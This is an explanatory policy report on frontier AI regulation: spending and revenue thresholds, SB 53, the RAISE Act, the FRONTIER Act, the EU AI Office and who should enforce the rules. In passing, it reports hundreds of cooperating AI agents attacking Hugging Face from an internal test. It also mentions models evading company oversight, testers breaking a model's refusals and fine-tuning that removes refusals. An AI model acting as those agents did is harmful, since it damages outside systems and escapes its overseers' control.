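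Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimated that only five to ten American firms were building frontier systems. Covered firms would have duties for all their risky work, including how they train models, protect secrets, vet staff and use models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan left open how strict the duties should be. A light version would only make companies disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest would resemble the constant inspection of nuclear power plants.

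### The case for regulating the company

Some dangers don't come from the properties of any one model. A foreign spy might steal a training method and use it to build a different model, or an employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company has a very capable agent with no secret information about pathogens, and a weaker model that has such information. Each might pass a test alone, but the agent could get the information from the weaker model.

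The Hugging Face attack fits this argument well. Hundreds of agents cooperated, which a test of a single copy would have missed. The leaders who dealt with the broken package store also didn't know what their staff had noticed in May. A rule about how a company passes warnings to its leaders would address that second failure more directly than a rule about the model.

Company-based rules also avoid some awkward definitions. If a law requires a report on every new model, officials have to decide whether a slightly adjusted version is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers instead report at regular intervals on everything they are training, storing or deploying, and report major decisions in between. Compute thresholds raise similar questions, such as whether to count a training run that failed and had to restart.

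A rule based on spending would also have borderline cases. The sample clause covers research aimed at models that can do "a wide range of intellectual tasks", and it is unclear whether that would include a carmaker's $2 billion self-driving programme. But legislators are used to arguing about company accounts, and companies change more slowly than models.

The best argument for a spending test is that a developer has the same duties whatever it finds in its model. If a law applied only to developers that had found a dangerous ability, a developer could avoid the law by not looking.

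### How far does the comparison with banks go?

Ball and Ramakrishnan likened AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. American regulators mostly assess drugs one at a time. A drug takes years to develop, and a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of what its maker does later. A bank offers its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators mostly supervise the bank itself. A large AI developer is similar, since millions of people may rely on a system that the company keeps changing and that attackers try to subvert.

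The comparison with bank supervision fails for open-weight models. Supervising a developer does nothing about copies it has already published, so an open model is more like a pill, except that anyone can alter it. Bank supervisors can also compare a bank's capital with its loans and learn from many earlier failures, whereas there is no agreed measure of how much protection an AI developer needs.

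Banking also shows how a size threshold can go wrong. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which the strictest federal rules automatically applied from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it collapsed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, but also found that lighter rules had made supervision less effective.

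### Whom do the recent laws cover?

The recent American laws combine tests of the model with tests of the company. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The main duties, which include publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

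New York originally used cost to help decide which models to regulate. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). It also covered models distilled from frontier models if they cost over $5 million in computing, according to JD Supra. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced both cost tests with California's revenue test and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois uses the same thresholds but doesn't require a framework or an annual audit until January 2028.

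The federal FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, has three tiers. Developers in the "large" tier would need a safety framework and an annual audit. Those in the "very large" tier would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The tiers may change. Trahan released a summary of a revised bill in November but not its full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

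Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) has a lower compute threshold and lets either revenue or spending bring a company under the rules.

| Law or proposal | Test of the model | Test of the company for the main duties | Which tests must a developer meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Both |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same | Both |
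| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | Both |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue; at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months | All three |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue; at least $10 billion of AI spending in 36 months | All three |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue; over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | The model test and either company test |
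| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | None | Over $1 billion in yearly spending on general-purpose AI research | The spending test alone |

### Three invented companies

A laboratory has revenue of $30 million a year, spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It counts as a frontier developer in all three states, but its revenue is only 6 per cent of the level at which the main duties apply. New York's fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers, so the laboratory could ignore even its basic duties there without risking a fine.

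Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory's spending of $4.5 billion over 36 months easily passes the "large" test, but its revenue might not. The summary from Representative Trahan's office seems to count revenue over 36 months as well, so three years at $30 million a year would total $90 million and put the laboratory in the "large" tier. If it had started selling only last year, its total would be $30 million and it would stay in the lowest tier.

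Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year and spends $8 billion of it on AI research, but its largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover the company, because the model is below their 10^26 threshold. It could run 10,000 copies of the model as agents and still have no duties under these laws. Anthropic's proposal would cover it.

A small firm that earns $5 million a year could download a published model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. California and New York wouldn't count the firm as a frontier developer, because it didn't use more than 10^26 operations itself. The Illinois General Assembly worded its definition slightly differently, but probably with the same result. The federal summary counts both the original training and any later "substantial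 modification" towards a model's total, but doesn't make clear whether a company that modifies another's model takes on the original total. At most, the firm would be in the lowest tier.

| Law or proposal | Laboratory | Giant | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | Basic duties only | No duties | Probably no duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Main duties only if its revenue passes $50 million | No duties | Basic duties at most |
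| Anthropic's proposal | Main duties | Main duties | No duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Main duties | Main duties | No duties |

California's main duties don't apply to the laboratory or the giant because the law joins its tests with "and". Using "or" would cover both, but also every supermarket chain with more than $500 million in revenue. An "or" works only when both tests relate to AI. Anthropic therefore requires a large model and either AI revenue or research spending. This covers the laboratory because of its research spending. The laboratory would have been exempt if Anthropic had required both revenue and spending, as the FRONTIER Act does.

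Legislators used "and" to spare smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said it covered only the "handful of companies" with the most powerful models and not start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it also supported sparing smaller companies, which it thought less likely to develop powerful models. But the laboratory, though it has little to sell, has a powerful model and $1.5 billion a year. One real company of this kind is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. At its founding, it planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence.

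Revenue tests also take effect late. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not be subject to California's main duties until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause avoids this delay by counting planned spending.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review its safeguards before using a frontier model extensively in its own work. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months.

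New York and Illinois have similar rules, but companies there need the agency's agreement to use a different schedule for their summaries, while companies in California can choose another reasonable schedule themselves. Anthropic's proposal would have companies' public risk reports cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones on sale.

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's annual revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold. If the research model behind most of the attack took more than 10^26 operations to train, the law required OpenAI to plan for the risks of using it. SB 53 didn't prevent the attack. It lets a company write its own risk framework, and the state relies on summaries that the company prepares.

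These duties also apply only to a large developer's frontier models. They wouldn't cover a swarm of models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations each, even if OpenAI ran it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about this gap a year before the attack, questioning whether hundreds of small models working together would be less dangerous than one large model. Their approach would cover the swarm, but the state laws largely wouldn't, because they regulate companies only in connection with large models.

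### Could companies restructure or stay abroad?

A developer might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spends enough to come under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Banking regulators, for example, ask whether companies are under common control. With so few frontier developers, a sudden reorganisation would also be obvious. The state laws add together the revenue of companies under common control, so three sister companies with $200 million each would count as one with $600 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also prevents an accounting trick by counting AI spending whether a company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years.

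California's SB 53 may leave a gap because it adds up affiliates' revenue but not their computing. One subsidiary could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another could continue training it with the same amount. Together they would pass the 10^26 threshold, but neither would alone. New York and Illinois probably close this gap by defining a "person" to include a group acting together, a clause that SB 53's definitions lack.

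Foreign developers aren't automatically exempt. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a Chinese company selling access to New Yorkers could have the same duties as OpenAI. Holding a company responsible is much harder if it publishes weights abroad and has no staff or income in the United States. Model-based rules have the same problem, but a use-based rule can at least be enforced against the local employer or hospital that runs the model.

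### Is size a good guide to danger?

Revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford the paperwork. California's law largely reflects this, because the officials who review its definitions each year must make sure that "large frontier developer" still refers to "well-resourced" companies. Research spending is a better guide to danger because it pays for the chips and staff that make models more capable. It is still a crude measure, because a company can spend $2 billion and produce a mediocre model.

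The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, develop and update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. This would be closer to what legislators care about, but it would bring back the incentive not to look for dangerous abilities. The incentive would be weaker if CAISI ran the tests, though CAISI would first have to know which companies to test, and a spending threshold is well suited to identifying them. A harmless company that crosses the threshold would have to assess its models and report that it found little, which is a modest burden for a firm spending over $1 billion a year.

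The objection that small companies may one day build dangerous models cheaply is harder to answer. SB 53 acknowledges that they might, and that more legislation may then be needed. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that the largest developers would still need rules, because new kinds of danger would probably appear in their models first. A separate law could cover a few smaller companies with dangerous models. But if thousands of people had such models, governments might consider restricting who could own or use them, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted they had no very good answer to this, though they thought heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified.

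Legislators can at least make thresholds easy to lower. Anthropic suggested that an agency review them at least once a year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but its summary mentions no power to lower them. If a $20 million training run could produce a model that helps people make pathogens, Congress would probably have to pass another law to apply the act's main duties to the model's developer.

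## Who should enforce the rules within a country?

Someone has to review the thresholds, read the reports and take developers to court. In 2023 governments disagreed over whether to give this work to existing regulators or a new one. In the United States, politicians now argue just as much about whether the federal government or the states should do it.

### Existing regulators or a new one?

Britain's white paper left AI to existing regulators, and four American agencies took a similar position in a joint statement on 25 April 2023. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission said their powers already covered automated systems. Lina Khan, who then ran the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

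A case that the EEOC settled that August shows how well this can work. iTutorGroup, which hired English tutors, used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company agreed to pay $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The EEOC could bring the case without an AI law or much technical knowledge, but it needed an applicant who thought to apply twice, the second time with a later date of birth, and who then got an interview.

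In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that called for a new independent agency to license companies developing advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. Both senators had raised concerns about a new agency at Sam Altman's hearing that May. Hawley said that industries usually capture the agencies meant to regulate them, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles" around any new agency that lacked scientific expertise. Their framework included both the agency and the right to sue.

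Existing regulators know their own industries, but few employ anyone who can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If every agency tried to hire such people, most would fail. This shortage is the best reason for a central body. That body could test models for other agencies, so the shortage doesn't justify moving cases about hiring and lending there too.

Existing regulators can also start immediately. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its new AI Office could not fine a developer of general-purpose models until August 2026. But some dangers are outside every existing regulator's remit. If a developer tests hacking agents carelessly, a health or banking regulator has no reason to get involved. The police can investigate after a break-in, but nobody is responsible for inspecting the test beforehand.

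A regulator that oversees only five or ten companies may get too close to them, especially if its staff used to work there or hope to work there later. An agency that oversees thousands of employers depends less on any one of them. But an agency without technical staff has to rely on what developers tell it, which may benefit developers as much as having a regulator that is too close to them.

Both kinds of regulator can change direction after an election. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of unintended discrimination, which is the usual kind when software learns a bias from old data. iTutorGroup's age limits were deliberate, so that case might have gone ahead anyway. But the EEOC would have been much less likely to pursue a company whose software had learned from past hiring data to favor younger applicants, even though Congress had not changed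 the law.

### Institutes that test but can't compel

Britain and the United States created their safety institutes to gain technical expertise without setting up a regulator. Both institutes depended on voluntary cooperation, and by April 2024 many companies had still not given them early access to their most advanced models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said many were waiting for the two institutes to agree on common procedures.

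Cooperation has improved since then. The American institute, now under another name, tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by agreement. A tester's lack of power may even help, because a company will probably reveal a weakness more readily to someone who can't fine it. But a company can refuse testing if it is worried about the results or in a hurry to release a model.

The American institute has also been easy for politicians to reshape. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards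 for Super Intelligence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill in June 2026 to put the centre into law. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself give it the power to compel anyone.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept federal testing voluntary. It required agencies to design a scheme in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants to make such reviews compulsory and put the National Security Agency in charge of them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He argued that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. In *The Path for Federal Frontier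 AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) similarly thought government would have to check developers itself at first, because a private market for this work doesn't exist yet.

### The EU AI Office

The EU gave its new body, the AI Office, much more power. The office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024, and it supervises the developers of general-purpose models throughout the EU. National authorities still enforce most of the AI Act's rules on uses, so they are mainly responsible for overseeing a bank's lending software. This resembles the division of labour suggested above, with local regulators for particular uses and a central body for the few companies that make the models.

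Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents from these developers, evaluate their models and order them to reduce a serious risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a model they consider dangerous.

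At the start of December, the office had held these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell how strictly it will use them. Fines take time because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

The office has limited independence because the Commission, which controls its budget and staff, also negotiates with Washington over trade and tries to attract AI investment to Europe. A commissioner who wanted to avoid a quarrel with an American company could put pressure on the office more easily than on a separate agency. But a separate agency would have taken even longer to set up.

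### State attorneys general

In the United States, the frontier AI laws that have passed depend heavily on state attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers. Under California's SB 53, companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive developers' reports, and the attorney general will bring the lawsuits.

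State attorneys general can act against AI companies under existing law. Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI under criminal law, and California's suit relies on public nuisance, an old doctrine that states have also used against opioid makers. Voters elect most attorneys general, which makes them fairly independent of Washington and gives them a reason to take on unpopular companies. Elections may also tempt them to choose cases that attract attention over those that reduce the most risk.

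The states' main weakness is a lack of expertise. A lawyer can handle many cases under Colorado's law on automated decisions without specialist help, but it is much harder to judge whether OpenAI's plan for its internal models is adequate. If a state can't tell a good plan from a bad one, it will mostly punish companies for missing deadlines, leaving out documents or making false statements.

California may go further. On 18 November, experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that the state set minimum safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, and require independent tests throughout a model's development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that the experts also wanted the state to be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If the legislature adopted these recommendations, California would need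 people who understood how developers train models, as well as lawyers.

### Can the president override state laws?

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop states from regulating AI in 2025. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

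A president can't repeal a state law, and an executive order can't bind a state legislature unless Congress has authorised it to, so Trump's order worked indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws the department judged onerous. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order. By June the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

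Withholding broadband money is also a strange way to make AI policy. A rural county could lose its internet connection because its state legislature had regulated chatbots, while the chatbot company would still have to obey the law. Even if every state had given in and dropped its rules, no federal rule would have replaced them. The president needed Congress to replace state laws with a national standard.

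### One national rule or many state rules?

A developer normally trains one model for the whole country. If Illinois wants one safety test and California another, the developer has to pass both or stop serving one of the states. The strictest large state can therefore set policy for everyone, including people who can't vote there. The federal government also has classified information about weapons that no state attorney general is likely to see. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, argued in June that a patchwork of 50 state laws would put the United States behind China.

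On frontier safety, however, the patchwork is still small, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are so similar. Their reporting deadlines differ, but a company that meets the shortest one satisfies all three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most ambitious had failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did had passed. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* described similar state laws as a route to a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

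States mostly agree on frontier safety, but their laws on uses of AI differ more, as the rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California show. Yet the main federal bill of 2026 would replace the state laws on frontier safety and leave the ones on uses alone. The case for national rules will get stronger if California adopts its experts' recommendations and other states don't.

ARI's president, Brad Carson, defended state regulation in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, arguing that state legislators had held technology companies to account for two decades while Congress stalled. States can also try different rules and learn from the results. Colorado replaced its first AI law, which would have been much harder to do if the law had been federal. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Marta Ziosi and 12 co-authors, argues that how California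 implements SB 53 will affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

People who want a national rule disagree over whether it should be a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress made developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. Either kind of rule would override California's 15-day deadline, but only a floor would let a state require reports within 24 hours. A floor guarantees everyone some protection, but doesn't give companies the single set of rules they want.

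A floor also produces hard comparisons. One law might require a private audit every year, and another an inspection by state officials every two years. It isn't obvious which protects people more, so a company would probably ask a court to decide. Congress could reduce these disputes by naming the state laws it wanted to keep. It could also set the standards itself and let state attorneys general enforce them, as it did with its 1998 law on children's online privacy. Enforcement by the states would help with a shortage of enforcers, but it wouldn't fix weak standards.

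### How the FRONTIER Act changed

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still have applied general laws and regulated models once they were in use. The draft would have put CAISI in charge, according to Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, and given it $100 million a year for three years.

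The June draft's line between developing a model and using it would have created a problem within weeks. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. Under the draft, a state could have used its ordinary criminal law to prosecute someone for hacking, but it probably could not have made a specific rule about how developers run such tests.

Civil society groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, criticised the draft's limits on state laws, while two technology trade groups supported the draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its focus on catastrophic risk, but told Roll Call (2026) that a national standard should "protect at least as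 much as it preempts". The legal think tank LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought Congress should not pass it. LawAI wanted narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard". The earlier bill would have blocked state rules on AI development in general, while this one barred new state obligations on disclosing risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. Policy Gradients, which supported the bill, saw this as an answer to the earlier criticism. But those three subjects are the main ones covered by the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* pointed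 out that the sponsors' summary listed all three laws among those the bill would displace.

The July bill also dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Employees could still have reported an incident to the government through a confidential channel, but the bill wouldn't have stopped their employer from sacking them for it. This weakens enforcement, since officials may have no other way to learn that a company's report is false.

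The July bill also changed the enforcer from CAISI to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this official would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license the private bodies that check developers. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. The commerce secretary would choose the under secretary, whereas the department's other under secretaries need the Senate's approval.

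The July bill authorised no money for this office, although the June draft had included $300 million in total for CAISI. A new official would have had six months to find staff and write rules for very complicated technology. The official would most likely have missed deadlines or relied heavily on rules drafted by industry. A Senate vote on the appointment would at least have let senators ask the nominee about ties to the companies.

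Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, pushed in August for a committee to consider the bill in September and for new language on containing models. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding standards set by government and a federal floor that left states free to do more.

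Trahan moved towards them after the November elections. Her revised bill, described in a summary dated 19 November, would keep state laws that protect people more and override weaker ones "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would put the work in an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. By the end of November Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

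Losing Obernolte would matter because a bill with Republican support is harder for the president to dismiss. The bill might also lose industry support, because Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a floor. Companies would have to follow national rules on top of any stricter state ones, and would lose much of what they hoped to gain from federal law.

### Which agency?

By late November, members of Congress had proposed at least five different federal enforcers.

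| Proposal | Main enforcer | Stage in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An under secretary of commerce for AI security | Introduced in the House |
| Trahan's revision | An Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department | Summary |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | The National Security Agency, under Commerce Department rules | Introduced in the House |
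| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | A new National AI Charter Authority, with Congress approving the largest companies | Outline |

The Commerce Department already has people who test models, but it also promotes American business. The National Security Agency has expertise in hacking and can handle secrets. But its secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to check whether it had been too lenient or too harsh with a company, and it has little reason to care about a biased hiring program. The new authority proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal would be funded by fees from the companies it oversaw, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). That would protect it from budget cuts by Congress, but could make it reluctant to close down a company that paid those fees.

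Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, announced another rival plan, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day as Trahan's summary. It was still an outline when they presented it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy's support gives it the Republican backing that Trahan's revision may lose. Senator Mark Warner had already used the same name in July for a different proposal. Under his plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the testing centre, would lead model testing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Warner's plan and many of the others.

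### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January. The National Law Review expects federal pre-emption of state AI laws to become far less likely, because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed.

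It will still be hard to pass a strong federal law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat votes yes, four Republicans have to join them. Trump has opposed binding rules and can veto a bill. Overriding him would take 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggested ways around this, such as starting with measures that both parties already like or adding AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass.

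Congress can investigate companies without the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore this request more easily than they could a law, but from January the same Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas.

Democrats in Congress disagree about who should lead their work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Such a committee could bring together members who now deal with AI separately. But in November Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI and challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership. Schumer won on 1 December and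 hasn't said what he thinks of a joint committee.

The dispute is partly about status, but it could affect which enforcer Congress chooses. The AI Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee, and Gottheimer's bill went to the committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence. Each committee has some reason to prefer an agency it already oversees. A select committee could compare the agencies more impartially, but its members would have less experience of running any of them. It also might not be able to send a bill to the full House.

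States may act on AI before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general can bring consumer protection cases against AI companies under existing state law, even if their legislatures never pass an AI law.

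## What should an enforcer be able to do?

An attorney general can sue an AI company that has injured people or lied to them, but has few ways of learning about a model that the company is still developing. A stronger enforcer could demand reports, send in auditors, withhold a licence or order a company to stop. Officials generally need more expertise to use the stronger powers, and do more damage when they misuse them.

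Suppose a developer's own testers find, three weeks before a planned release, that a new model can guide an untrained person through one of the hardest steps in making a dangerous virus. The model is meant to refuse such requests, but the testers got past its refusals in an afternoon. The managers can postpone the release, try to fix the safeguards in time, or release the model as it is.

### Voluntary promises

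In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release with outside help, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. They carried no penalties, but the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as deception, as it has done with privacy policies. However, some of these promises are so vague that it would struggle to prove a company had broken them.

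*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. The scores covered only what the companies had made public, and a company might guard its weights carefully without describing how. Even so, outsiders could not check whether most of these companies were protecting their weights.

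Companies can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But managers are most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, so the pledge no longer applies when it would have mattered most. A rule that bound every developer would remove this reason for not pausing.

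The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the developer in the example had signed, its board committee would probably hear about the virus finding, but its managers could still release the model on time.

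### Voluntary review by the government

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave companies a way to show the government their models early. He had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it might hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The dispute was partly about how long the government could have a model before other trusted partners received it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

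President Trump's executive order on frontier AI directed the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests for identifying the models it covers. It also ruled out any mandatory licence or clearance before release, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Agencies therefore cannot impose either under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order also prioritised prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this does not address developers that release dangerous models.

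Government testers can use secret information that no company has, so this kind of review could add to even a careful developer's own work. But thirty days is too short to repeat the laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices make a virus, which took eight weeks. Written tests are quicker but less reliable. The two agencies also specialise in computer security, not biology. Even if they confirmed the virus finding, the order would give them no power to delay the release.

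### Disclosure and incident reports

A legal duty to disclose is harder to escape than a promise. The state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents quickly, but the virus finding isn't an incident, because nobody has been hurt and nobody has stolen or lost control of anything. Under California's SB 53, the developer would instead have to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks in the report it publishes with the new model, so the public would learn of the danger on the day it could start using the model.

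SB 53 does more if the company has already made a specific promise in its safety framework. If the framework says the company won't release a model with this ability until its safeguards work, releasing it anyway would break the law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company could first weaken the framework and then release the model before telling the public, because it would have 30 days to publish the change and its reasons.

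The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would also allow 30 days to publish a justification. It would limit the loophole by having a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks. Its fines would also be larger, because each day of a violation would count separately. At the maximum of $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million. Developers could black out parts of their public reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, but the official would receive the full text.

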